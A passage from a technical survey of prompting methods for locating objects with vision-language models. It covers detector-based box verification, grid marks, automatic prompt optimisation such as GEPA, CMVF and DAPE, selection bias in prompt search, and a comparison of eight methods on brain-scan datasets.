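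The method beats multiple choice both when one box is judged True and when several are. In the 41% of cases with one True, it was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 72.4% for multiple choice. In the 45.5% with several, it was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 58.2%. Hu and Liu suggest that judging one box is easier because other boxes don't clutter the image. In another 2.5% of cases, the detector supplied no valid box, so the VLM could not have answered correctly.

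The same paper also shows that a grid's design matters. For pictures of animals arranged in rows and columns, drawing lines between the cells raised GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the animal in a given cell from 47.2% to 92.2%. The grid that Izadi and colleagues tried may have helped so little because it cut across scattered shapes, whereas these lines followed a structure already in the picture.

### Describing each candidate in words

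GroundingAgent, from *Connecting the Dots*, also relies on a detector, but a text-only model makes the final decision. A VLM first captions the whole image. The text model uses the caption and the request to list the kinds of object to look for, and YOLO-World draws boxes around them. The VLM then describes each candidate from a version of the image with the candidate outlined in red and the background blurred. Finally, the text model reasons step by step over the descriptions and box coordinates, and accepts or rejects each candidate.

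The detector's boxes included the target for 93.8% of requests on the RefCOCO family, but the final accuracy was 65.1%, so the system chose correctly in about 69% of the cases where it could have. When Luo and colleagues replaced the VLM's description of the target with the original request, accuracy rose to 90.6%. They interpret this as evidence that the text model reasons well and that poor descriptions are the bottleneck. The experiment does show that a loss occurs between the image and the text, but it isn't a fair test of reasoning, because the text model only has to find the description that repeats the request.

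This loss is a good reason to let the VLM judge each region directly, as in binary verification. Chain-of-Caption similarly shows the VLM a crop of its own box.

### What the extra calls cost

The methods differ in where the final position comes from and how often they call a model. The last column counts calls to VLMs and text models, but not the detector.

| Method | Source of marks or candidates | Source of final position | Calls per request |
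|---|---|---|---|
| VISER | Fixed lines | No position in the tests | 1 |
| Mark-Grid | Fixed grid | Cells the VLM names | 2 |
| Chain-of-Ground | The VLM's last guess | Coordinates the VLM writes | 2 or 3 |
| DetToolChain | Tools the VLM chooses | Coordinates the VLM writes | 5 in one example |
| Binary verification | Detector | Detector's box | About 7 |
| GroundingAgent | Detector | Detector's box | Up to about 22 |

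Binary verification makes one model call to name the category, one for each box (an average of five on RefCOCO), and another to choose in just over half of cases. GroundingAgent makes two calls at the start, then describes and judges each of at most ten candidates.

More calls don't always increase the delay proportionally. Binary verification takes only two or three rounds because a developer can send all the true-or-false questions at once. Mark-Grid needs the first answer before it can enlarge the image. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mark-Grid took 27.0 seconds per request, compared with 7.2 seconds without marks.

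### The brain scan with a grid, and with checks

For a mark-based version of the brain-scan request, a program draws a thin red 8 × 8 grid on the scan and numbers the cells from 0 to 63:

> The scan has a red grid over it, with a number at the centre of each cell. For every area that looks abnormal, give the numbers of the leftmost, topmost, rightmost and bottommost cells that contain part of it. Answer in JSON, with one entry per area: {"cells": [left, top, right, bottom], "label": "what it is"}. If there is no such area, answer only: none.

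On a 512 × 512 pixel scan, each cell is 64 pixels wide. A lesion at [100, 100, 200, 200] spans three columns and three rows, and the model might correctly answer [17, 10, 19, 26]. If the program uses the centres of the outer cells as edges, the box is [96, 96, 224, 224] and the IoU is 10,000 / 16,384 = 0.61.

The program can then enlarge the nine cells and add a new grid whose cells each span 24 pixels of the original scan. If the model again names the right cells, the box becomes [100, 100, 196, 196], with an IoU of 0.92. This lesion happens to fit the grid well, but in the worst case each edge is off by 12 pixels. For a lesion at [88, 88, 208, 208], the same cells give an IoU of 0.64. A printed number could completely cover a lesion only 10 pixels wide.

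A checking version needs a source of candidates. A detector trained on everyday photographs is unlikely to recognise a lesion, so the VLM can propose boxes itself. The first request asks for up to five areas that might be abnormal, including doubtful ones. For each, the program sends the whole scan with a thin red box just outside the area, and an enlarged crop without the box:

> The first image shows a scan with one area outlined in red. The second image shows that area enlarged. Does this area look abnormal? If you are not certain, answer False. Answer only True or False.

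Seeing the whole scan lets the model compare the two halves of the brain, which it couldn't do with only a crop. The program keeps every box the model answers True for, since a scan can have several lesions, and reports "none" if every answer is False. Hu and Liu's rule chooses a box even in that case, so it would produce a false alarm on every healthy scan with at least one candidate box.

Suppose the candidates are a box at [104, 98, 205, 203], a normal fluid-filled space and a bright spot near the skull. If the model accepts only the first, the answer is one box with an IoU of 0.87. The check removes two false alarms, but it can't tighten the remaining box or find a lesion that the first request missed.

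Each extra candidate also adds a chance of error. If the model wrongly accepts a normal area with probability f, and its errors are independent, a healthy scan with m candidates stays free of false boxes with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. With f at 10% and five candidates, that is 59%, so about four healthy scans in ten would get at least one false box. GroundingAgent limits its candidates by discarding boxes that cover less than 2.5% of the image. On this scan, that rule would discard a tight box around any square lesion less than about 81 pixels wide.

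## Automatic prompt optimisation: searching for a better instruction

Finding a good prompt by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program to propose prompts, score each one on examples with known answers, and keep the best. A proposed prompt may include a role, a request for reasoning or extra rules, so the search can draw on most of the methods described above. The model's weights stay the same, but the search needs labelled examples and a good deal of computation.

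### The loop that most methods share

Two models usually take part: a target model, which does the task, and an optimiser model, which writes prompts for it. Most methods follow roughly these steps:

1. A developer supplies one or more seed prompts, often just a plain request.
2. The target model answers the examples in a development set under each prompt, and a program scores the answers.
3. The optimiser model reads some of the results and proposes revised prompts.
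4. The program scores the revisions in the same way and keeps the best.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.

The score of a prompt p is its average over the N development examples:

V(p) = (1 / N) × Σ s(f(xᵢ, p), yᵢ).

Here f(xᵢ, p) is the target model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and s is a measure such as IoU. A program can calculate V(p) for any prompt but not which change of wording would raise V(p), so it has to try changes and score them. Many methods split the development set into a training part, whose errors they show to the optimiser, and a validation part, which they use to choose between prompts.

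Step 2 accounts for much of the compute. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) describes a search of 100 rounds, each scored on about 260 problems (3.5% of GSM8K's training set). Finding one prompt therefore requires at least 26,000 answers. After the search, the chosen prompt takes no more compute to use than any other of the same length.

### What the optimiser reads

The best-known methods differ mainly in what they show the optimiser and in which prompts they keep.

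OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), gives the optimiser a description of the task, a few examples, and earlier prompts with their scores. If "Mark abnormal areas" scored 0.21 and "Compare the two halves of the brain, then mark abnormal areas" scored 0.26, the optimiser might propose another prompt that includes a comparison. The optimiser has to infer what went wrong from the scores alone.

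In ProTeGi (2023), the optimiser reads wrong answers and writes a criticism of the prompt, such as "The prompt doesn't say that normal structures can be bright", then revises the prompt to address it. Researchers often call the criticism a "textual gradient" because it suggests a direction for the next change. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) also compares the approach to gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training. The comparison is loose, because a criticism can be wrong and the revised prompt has to be scored to see whether it helped.

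ProTeGi also uses beam search, keeping several of the best prompts in each round and revising all of them, so one unlucky revision can't end the search. It saves computation by testing some candidates more than others, as Zhou and Cheng (2026) note in their review of earlier methods in *Explore More, Validate Less*.

MIPROv2 searches for an instruction and a set of worked examples together, because the best instruction may depend on the examples. For instance, a sentence explaining the answer format adds little once the prompt contains three correctly formatted answers. The number of combinations grows quickly, since ten instructions and ten sets of examples make 100. With images, extra examples can also make results worse, as they did when Gare and colleagues added them to Qwen3-VL-8B's prompt.

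*GEPA* (2025) describes a method that has the optimiser read the target model's whole record of an attempt, including its reasoning and any use of tools. Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks a parent prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of training examples.
2. The optimiser reads the records and the feedback on each answer, works out what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
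3. The program tests the revision on the same small batch. If it does better than its parent, the program scores it on the full validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA chooses parents from the prompts that score highest on some validation examples, even if their averages are low. The invented scores below show why.

| Prompt | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
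| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

A search that kept the two prompts with the best averages would keep A and C and discard B, the only prompt that works on the third scan. GEPA would keep A and B as parents, and a later revision might combine what makes each work. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) records a short GEPA search on competition mathematics. The one-line seed prompt scored 85.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy, format and reliability. The first revision, with instructions to give only the final answer and to keep exact values instead of decimals, scored 86.8. A revision of that prompt, with instructions for writing multiple-choice answers, scored 91.9. Two other proposed prompts failed on their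 small batches, so GEPA did not run them on the full validation set.

*GEPA* reports gains of more than 10% over MIPROv2, including a 12% gain in accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. It also reports a better final score than reinforcement learning achieved with 24,000 attempts.

Scoring a prompt on the full validation set takes a lot of compute, and GEPA's original design runs its rounds one after another. Zhou and Cheng separated generating prompts from validating them. They first built a pool of 100 prompts using only small batches, then chose 20 to score on the full validation set, either at random or with a small predictor trained on earlier scores. One or the other of these methods did best in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, even though the GEPA runs they were compared against had 30 full validations. Neither method was consistently better, so the scores of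 some prompts are evidently of little use for predicting which of the others will do well.

### Letting the optimiser see the image

On image tasks, these optimisers usually still read only text. They learn that the model misread a chart, but can't see that it overlooked a small label on an axis. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, addressed this in July 2026 with Cross-Modal Visual Feedback (CMVF), which uses a VLM as the optimiser. Each step works as follows:

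1. The target model answers the training questions with the current prompt, and the program collects the ones it got wrong.
2. For each wrong answer, the optimiser receives only the image and the question, and describes the visual evidence that bears on the question.
3. The optimiser then receives up to 30 of these descriptions together with the questions, the target model's answers and the correct answers. It summarises what the target model repeatedly overlooks.
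4. The optimiser rewrites the prompt so that the target model checks for those things before answering.

The optimiser is not given the correct answer in the second step because it might otherwise invent a visual reason for it. After 20 steps, the program returns the prompt that did best on the validation questions. This prompt is ordinary text, about 205 tokens long, so the target model needs no extra calls to use it.

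Liu and colleagues compared CMVF with five optimisers that don't see images: OPRO, ProTeGi, DSPy (the framework that includes MIPROv2), TextGrad and REVOLVE. The last two are also based on written criticism. Each search used 150 training and 150 validation questions, with Qwen3.5-9B as the optimiser model. The table shows average accuracy on eight question-answering datasets, five of them medical.

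| Optimiser | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Phi-3.5-vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 62.3 | 53.4 | 54.4 | 50.9 |
| ProTeGi | 70.4 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 53.5 |
| DSPy | 72.0 | 56.1 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| TextGrad | 70.3 | 58.6 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| REVOLVE | 70.3 | 58.2 | 54.7 | 53.7 |
| CMVF | 75.0 | 60.1 | 58.7 | 55.9 |

CMVF beat the strongest other optimiser by 2.4 points on average across the four models. Liu and colleagues ran four further datasets with only Qwen3.5-4B, and there CMVF led by 3.3 points. It did not win on every dataset. On charts, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.1% with CMVF and 59.4% with DSPy. The main comparison leaves out the seed prompt, so it doesn't show how much any optimiser improved on a plain request.

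The prompts suggest why seeing the image helps. For questions about text in photographs, CMVF's instruction was to scan the whole image and read small text, and it scored 71.5%. TextGrad's instruction was to ignore any text the model couldn't verify by looking, which is poor advice for a reading task, and it scored 63.8%. OPRO's prompt began "Imagine your mind is a vast, still pond" and scored 69.1%, higher than TextGrad's, so the prompt that looks more sensible to a person isn't always the better one.

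Searches can also fail badly. On charts, OPRO's three runs with Qwen3.5-4B averaged 25.1% with a standard deviation of 28.4, so at least one run must have ended below 10%.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, much of the gain they attribute to the images came from summarising the failures. TextGrad averaged 70.3% with Qwen3.5-4B, and longer feedback without images raised this to 71.9%. Replacing that feedback with separate descriptions of the failed images added 0.9 points, bringing the score to 72.8%. The full method, which summarises the descriptions together with the errors, added another 2.2 points and reached 75.0%. Carrying summaries over from earlier steps lowered the score to 72.1%, probably because they described faults that later prompts had already fixed.

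The search took 2.6 hours with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 2.1 hours for TextGrad and 5.9 for ProTeGi. None of these datasets requires a bounding box. For visual grounding, an optimiser could use images with the predicted and correct boxes drawn on them, which would show whether the model chose the wrong object or misjudged the edges of the right one.

### DAPE: contrasting the best and worst prompts

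Li and colleagues searched for prompts that produce better boxes on the NOVA brain scans. Their method, Distribution-Aware Prompt Evolution (DAPE), starts with the plain request and asks Gemini 3 Flash for five variations. The program scores each version by its mAP on 100 development scans. In each round, it gives Gemini a few of the best and worst prompts so far and asks it to work out what distinguishes them and write one improved prompt. Once even the weaker prompts beat the plain request, the program asks Gemini to combine the strengths of the good prompts instead. The search stops when the top three scores are almost identical.

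Like OPRO's optimiser, Gemini receives prompts and scores but no scans or boxes. The table shows the published scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues don't give the IoU threshold for the development scores. The scores in the last column come from 806 other scans, and for each scan they averaged the boxes from eight answers.

| Model | Plain prompt | Four later prompts, in order | Test mAP@50, plain → chosen |
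|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.120 | 0.070, 0.140, 0.120, 0.130 | 0.089 → 0.127 |
| 7B | 0.120 | 0.130, 0.130, 0.110, 0.110 | 0.128 → 0.141 |
| 32B | 0.190 | 0.178, 0.177, 0.200, 0.190 | 0.204 → 0.214 |
| 72B | 0.210 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.187, 0.230 | 0.229 → 0.260 |

The development scores change little. For the 3B model, they range from 0.07 to 0.14, and the best prompt beats the plain one by only 0.02. The two prompts that came after the best one differ from it by little more than the word "visually", yet they scored 0.01 and 0.02 lower, so a minor change in wording had about as large an effect as the whole gain over the plain prompt. If mAP behaved like the share of 100 scans answered correctly, its standard error at 0.12 would be about 0.03. This rough estimate suggests that 100 scans are too few to rank these prompts reliably.

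On the held-out scans, which are better evidence, the chosen prompt did better with all four models at a threshold of 0.50. At 0.75 the gains were small, from 0.041 to 0.052 for the 3B model and from 0.058 to 0.060 for the 72B model, and the 32B model's score fell slightly. This fits the idea that wording affects which area the model picks more than how closely it draws the box. Li and colleagues' full system also runs the model on rotated, resized and flipped copies of each scan and checks which boxes agree, so its larger gains can't be attributed to the prompt search alone. In their tests on NOVA, an OPRO-style search also improved the 3B model's score, but a ProTeGi-style search drastically lowered it.

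In the second round for both the 7B and 72B models, Gemini changed the requested coordinate order from x first to y first. The scores stayed the same, at 0.130 and 0.200. The models probably ignored the change and kept writing x first, much as *FindIt* found with Qwen3-VL. If a model had followed the instruction, its boxes would have been read with x and y swapped, and the search would have rejected the whole prompt. A developer can avoid this by keeping the format instructions fixed and letting the optimiser rewrite only the rest.

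### Searching for the right name for an object

Open-vocabulary detectors, such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, draw boxes around whatever a short phrase names. Their prompts are so short that a program can search them systematically without an optimiser model. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to prompt four such detectors to find the flowers of the cowpea, a kind of bean. They varied eight parts of the phrase, including the plant's name, colour, size, growth stage, grammar, and things to exclude. Starting from "a flower", they changed one part at a time, which gave 40 prompts per detector, and then combined the values that worked best.

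The search used 500 computer-generated images, for which the software already has the position of every flower, so no one had to label them by hand. The prompts were then tested on 268 real photographs, and the table shows mAP@50 on those photographs.

| Detector | "a flower" | Best combined prompt from the search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO World | 0.061 | "a single yellow cowpea flower", with open petals and three exclusions, plus a bouquet emoji | 0.374 |
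| SAM3 | 0.368 | "a single yellow cowpea flower" with visible petals, plus a blossom emoji | 0.544 |
| OWLv2 | 0.001 | "a single yellow pea flower with open petals, not a bud" | 0.325 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.041 | "small flower" | 0.085 |

These gains are far larger than DAPE's, partly because the starting phrase was so poor. The best wording differs by detector. Grounding DINO scored 0.169 with the single word "flower", higher than with any of the combined prompts. A detector trained on labelled photographs of these flowers scored 0.763, so a good phrase makes up only part of the difference.

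A higher-scoring phrase isn't always more useful. With OWLv2, "a closed bud" scored 0.350 on the photographs, more than the combined prompt in the table. Lundqvist and colleagues suspect that the phrase steers the model towards small objects. They rejected the phrase because in practice the model would also box real buds and other small green parts of the plant.

When the researchers repeated the search for cowpea pods, a small language model suggested new words to try, including "mottled". SAM3 scored 0.429 with "a single mottled pea pod, not a leaf, not a stem", compared with 0.039 with "a pod" and 0.100 with a phrase the researchers had adapted from the flower prompt.

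Across flowers and pods, prompts found by searching on generated images beat prompts found by searching on real photographs in five of eight comparisons. This is a good result because the search on real photographs had the advantage of choosing its prompts on the same photographs used to score them.

It is even possible to rank phrases without any images. Choi and Greer (2025), in *Beyond General Prompts*, had GPT-4o write phrases for a target, such as goggles, and for objects that a detector might confuse with it, such as sunglasses. A text model then measured how similar in meaning the phrases were. One version of the score for a phrase t is

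score(t) = similarity(t, target name) − highest similarity(t, any phrase for a confusable object).

Subtracting the maximum similarity ranked "safety goggles" first, which raised OWLv2's average precision from 0.256 with "goggles" to 0.542. Subtracting the average similarity ranked "swimming goggles" first, which gave 0.356. On a second dataset, of stop signs, subtracting the average worked better than subtracting the maximum, so a developer would need some labelled images to choose between the two versions.

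Prompt search can also help a robot find its target. *VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, on placing an object on the board that matches a concept, such as an arrow or a weather symbol. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 55.2% when GEPA rewrote the commands. Such models learn from short, repetitive commands about everyday objects, so they can fail on an unusual name even when the object is easy to see. Calling a champagne glass "the tall white glass", for example, can help.

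### Mixed results on text tasks

Two studies from October 2026 found that a search often achieves nothing. Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA and SkillOpt with two open models, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimiser. SkillOpt edits a page of advice that the model reads before each task, and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages, and MATH-500 of competition problems. The table shows scores on questions that the searches did not use.

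| Task and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

GEPA clearly helped in mathematics. On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. GEPA returned that prompt unchanged with Qwen3.8-27B, and SkillOpt made both models significantly worse. With DeepSeek, the only edit SkillOpt accepted was an instruction to include qualifiers. The model then answered "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211", and the scoring program penalised the extra words.

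Giummarra and colleagues also examined GEPA's gain in mathematics. With GEPA's prompt, DeepSeek got 18 problems right that it had previously got wrong, while 4 went the other way. In 12 of the 18, the model had earlier run out of space before giving a final answer. In the other 6, its earlier answer had been correct but in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. They found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty mathematics. Similarly, searching for a prompt that produces better bounding boxes could raise the score just by finding the coordinate format that suits the model.

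Each search took between 6 and 40 hours on a laptop. With Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA's prompt for mathematics also increased the input from about 160 to 1,400 tokens per problem, although the model then answered faster.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared a search for a better prompt with simpler ways of using the same labelled examples. GPT-4o-mini was tested on six sets of questions about mathematics, logic, facts and everyday situations. The plain prompt averaged 74.5%. A search based on errors, in the style of *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on the number of examples. Putting 200 fixed examples in the prompt gave 77.8%. Retrieving the five most similar examples for each question, from a pool of 300, gave 78.3%.

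The difference between the best and second-best methods was not statistically significant on any dataset. The search was also weak, with only three rounds and GPT-4o-mini as its own optimiser. Even so, a developer with a few hundred labelled examples has reason to try showing the model some of them before running a search, at least on text tasks.

### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

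A search picks the prompt with the highest score, and a high score comes partly from luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each is right half the time on yes-or-no questions. The program scores each one on its own random sample of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors (7.7 points here) above the true value. The winner will therefore score about 58%, although its true accuracy is 50%, the same as all the others.

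Testing more prompts makes this worse. With 100 prompts, the winner would look about 12.5 points better by chance. Adding questions reduces this gain slowly, to about 4 points with ten prompts and 400 questions each. Giummarra and colleagues use a simpler formula, in which the gain from chance is √(2 ln k) standard errors for k prompts. For ten prompts with the original, smaller number of questions, it gives 10.7 points, which is somewhat too high.

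A program usually tests all prompts on the same questions, so an easy set raises every score without affecting the ranking. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of 0.75, chance differences between prompts are half as large as with independent scores, and the best of ten looks about 4 points better by chance.

Giummarra and colleagues estimated how much their searches with DeepSeek could gain by chance. For each question, they took the difference in score between the chosen prompt and the seed, subtracted the average difference, and flipped the signs at random to simulate a prompt no better than the seed. They simulated as many prompts as the search had tried, kept the best, and repeated this 20,000 times. The table compares the typical gain from chance with the actual results.

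| Search | Candidates tried | Typical gain from chance | Gain during the search | Gain on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

The only gain that exceeded the typical effect of chance was also the only one that held up on the test. But a large gain during the search does not guarantee a better test score. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, SkillOpt's score on the selection set rose by 15.6 points, yet its test score was 3.2 points lower than the one-line prompt's. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The selection score started at only 62.0, while the one-line prompt scored 82.2 on the test, so the edits may have fixed a problem that the one-line prompt never had.

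The remedy is a held-out test set, which the program doesn't use for feedback or to choose a prompt. After the search, the developer runs the seed prompt and the winning prompt on it once. The difference between the two scores is a fair estimate of the real gain, because luck in the search can't carry over to new examples. If the developer dislikes the result, changes the search and tests again on the same examples, the test set gradually becomes part of the development set, and its scores become inflated too.

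A held-out test of one prompt still doesn't show how reliable the search is. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated all four searches with Qwen3.8-27B, three produced a different result. GEPA's mathematics test score was 85.2 in the first run and 90.4 in the second. Part of the difference comes from server failures, which left 26 questions unanswered in the first run and one in the second.

### Using the prompt with another model

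A search is more useful if the prompt it finds also works with other models. Liu and colleagues took the prompts CMVF had found for three other models and gave them to Qwen3.5-4B. These prompts averaged between 71.5% and 73.1%, compared with 75.0% for the prompt CMVF had found for Qwen3.5-4B itself. All three beat the prompt TextGrad had found for that model, at 70.3%, although one fell just short of DSPy's 72.0%. A list of things to check, such as the units on a chart, depends more on the task than on the model, which probably explains why much of the benefit carried over.

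Other prompts depend more on the model. The wording that raised YOLO World from 0.061 to 0.374 is much longer than the single word that suits Grounding DINO. DAPE selected plain visual terms such as "atypical brightness or darkness" for the 3B model and a radiologist role for the 72B model. A prompt found for another model is therefore a reasonable starting point for a new search, but it needs testing against the plain request before use.

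### The brain scan with a search

Suppose a developer has 300 labelled brain scans. They could use 100 to find errors for the optimiser to read, 100 to choose between prompts, and 100 as the test set. All scans from one patient should go in the same set, because otherwise the test could include patients already used in the search. Each set also needs some healthy scans. If every scan used in the search contained a lesion, a prompt that didn't allow the answer "none" would not be penalised.

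The developer fixes the lines about JSON and lets the optimiser rewrite only the first part. After ten attempts, the winner might be:

> Compare the left and right halves of the brain. Mark every area that is clearly brighter or darker than the matching area on the other side. Do not mark the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain. Answer in JSON, with one entry per area: {"box": [x1, y1, x2, y2], "label": "what it is"}. If there is no such area, answer only: none.

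On the 100 scans used to choose the prompt, the plain request gives a correct answer for 40 and the new prompt for 46. The best of ten equally good prompts could easily score that high by chance. On the 100 test scans, the plain request is right for 41 and the new prompt for 43. The new prompt corrects seven of the plain request's errors and makes five new ones. Chance alone would often produce a seven-to-five split, so the developer doesn't yet have a good reason to replace the plain request.

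## Eight prompting methods compared on the same brain scans

Most of the studies so far test one or two prompting methods on their own choice of models and tasks, so their scores can't show which method is best for drawing boxes. *Dynamic Decision Learning*, the April 2026 paper that introduced DAPE, comes closest to a direct comparison. Li and colleagues ran eight methods on the same brain scans, with the same models and scoring. At an IoU threshold of 0.25, the eight methods scored lower than the plain request in 47 of 62 comparisons.

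### The scans and the prompts

The models are the 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family from early 2025. Each was tested on finding abnormalities in two sets of scans.

*NOVA* (Bercea, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the harder set. Its 906 scans come from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed library of teaching cases, and keep the natural mix of 281 rare conditions. Two trainee neuroradiologists marked each scan independently, and the team merged their boxes where the IoU was above 0.3. A senior neuroradiologist decided the 247 scans on which the two still disagreed. A model's box must therefore match the reference much more closely to pass at an IoU of 0.75 than the two readers' boxes had to match each other.

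The easier set, BTD, has 293 test scans covering three common kinds of tumour (124 pituitary tumours, 91 meningiomas and 78 gliomas). Because every scan shows a tumour, a prompt can raise the score just by making a model less likely to answer that it sees nothing. The score doesn't measure how the same prompt would affect answers on healthy scans.

Li and colleagues kept 100 scans from each set for development, which left 806 NOVA scans for testing. Bercea and colleagues had designed NOVA purely for evaluation, with no development set. The six hand-written methods start at a disadvantage because they use no labels, while the prompt searches and the fine-tuning learned from the labelled development scans.

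The plain request is for boxes around any abnormal areas in JSON, or the words "no target". The hand-written methods are chain-of-thought, visual description, role-play as a senior neuroradiologist, strict constraints on position and format, VISER's lines across the image, and the instruction written into the image. The other two are automatic searches in the style of OPRO and ProTeGi.

The table gives mAP@25. The last three rows, included for comparison, are two kinds of fine-tuning and Dynamic Decision Learning (DDL), the method that Li and colleagues propose. A dash means they did not run that combination.

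| Method | NOVA 3B | NOVA 7B | NOVA 32B | NOVA 72B | BTD 3B | BTD 7B | BTD 32B | BTD 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.221 | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.418 | 0.348 | 0.496 | 0.571 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0.270 | 0.256 | 0.110 | 0.328 | 0.463 |
| Visual description | 0.197 | 0.201 | 0.403 | 0.343 | 0.340 | 0.217 | 0.524 | 0.606 |
| Role-play | 0.226 | 0.292 | 0.150 | 0.466 | 0.355 | 0.316 | 0.297 | 0.625 |
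| Strict constraints | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.348 | 0.204 | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.497 | 0.466 |
| VISER | 0.239 | 0.193 | 0.290 | 0.324 | 0.412 | 0.225 | 0.406 | 0.543 |
| Instruction in image | 0.036 | 0.188 | 0.154 | 0.361 | 0.191 | 0.164 | 0.210 | 0.701 |
| OPRO-style search | 0.282 | 0.327 | 0.371 | 0.471 | 0.408 | 0.249 | 0.531 | 0.603 |
| ProTeGi-style search | 0.039 | 0.125 | 0.087 | – | 0.188 | 0.130 | 0.188 | – |
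| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.225 | 0.287 | 0.395 | – | 0.429 | 0.345 | 0.494 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.283 | 0.360 | – | – | 0.479 | 0.578 | – | – |
| DDL | 0.298 | 0.369 | 0.454 | 0.500 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.602 | 0.650 |

### What helped and what hurt

Chain-of-thought lowered the scores of all four models on both sets at all three thresholds. On NOVA, the 3B model fell from 0.221 to 0.092 and the 72B model from 0.411 to 0.270. These losses are far larger than the few points that Kancheti and colleagues measured on multiple-choice questions.

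If a model only failed to finish some of its answers, its score should fall by roughly the same proportion at every threshold. The 7B model's score on NOVA fits this pattern, falling 65% at 0.25 and 69% at 0.75. On BTD, however, the 72B model's score fell 19% at 0.25 and 61% at 0.75, so its remaining boxes must have fitted the tumours less closely. This counts against the idea that written reasoning affects which object a model picks but not where it draws the edges of the box.

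Role-play made almost no difference on NOVA for the two smallest models, where a gain of 0.005 amounts to about four of the 806 scans. The same role cut the 32B model's score from 0.406 to 0.150 but raised the 72B model's from 0.411 to 0.466. Expertise doesn't explain why a persona would hurt one model and help the next size up. The 32B model may have answered with a long clinical report instead of a list of boxes, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm that.

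On NOVA, strict constraints helped only the 3B model and halved the 72B model's score. This resembles Khan's finding that rules help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. The pattern didn't hold on BTD, where the constraints made the 3B model worse and left the 32B model's score unchanged.

Putting the instruction in the image gave the worst result on NOVA with the 3B model (0.036) and the best on BTD with the 72B model (0.701). A small model may not read the printed text well enough to learn that it should return boxes in JSON. The 72B model evidently could read it, but it still did worse on NOVA than with the plain request. Visual description helped the two largest models on BTD but no model on NOVA. VISER helped only the 3B model on NOVA, and only slightly.

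The OPRO-style search did better than any hand-written prompt on NOVA with the 3B, 7B and 72B models, but it lowered the 32B model's score there and the 7B model's score on BTD, the latter from 0.348 to 0.249. Scores fell sharply wherever Li and colleagues ran the ProTeGi-style search. A search that keeps its starting prompt as a candidate should rarely finish far below that prompt, because it can always return to it. The drop from 0.221 to 0.039 therefore suggests that this version discarded the plain request or that its final prompt broke the output format, so the result is weak evidence against ProTeGi itself.

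At a threshold of 0.75, even the successful prompts lose most of their advantage. The eight methods beat the plain request in only 6 of the 62 comparisons, and five of those gains were below 0.01. The next table shows how much each of the 72B model's scores differs from its score with the plain request.

| Method, 72B model | NOVA, 0.25 | NOVA, 0.75 | BTD, 0.25 | BTD, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
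| Role-play | +0.055 | −0.002 | +0.054 | −0.009 |
| OPRO-style search | +0.060 | −0.001 | +0.032 | −0.019 |
| Visual description | −0.068 | −0.014 | +0.035 | −0.001 |
| Instruction in image | −0.050 | −0.007 | +0.130 | +0.032 |
| DDL | +0.089 | +0.042 | +0.079 | +0.040 |

With role-play, the 72B model located more of the abnormalities roughly, but no more of them precisely. At the 0.75 threshold, only DDL and placing the instruction in the image showed gains. The in-image instruction gained only on BTD, and DDL changes more than the prompt's wording.

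### Agreement across eight views

DDL combines a prompt chosen by DAPE with a check on whether the model draws the same box when the scan changes slightly. For each scan it works as follows:

1. A program makes seven altered copies of the scan, using rotations of up to 3 degrees, changes of size by about a tenth, shifts of up to 20 pixels, and mirroring.
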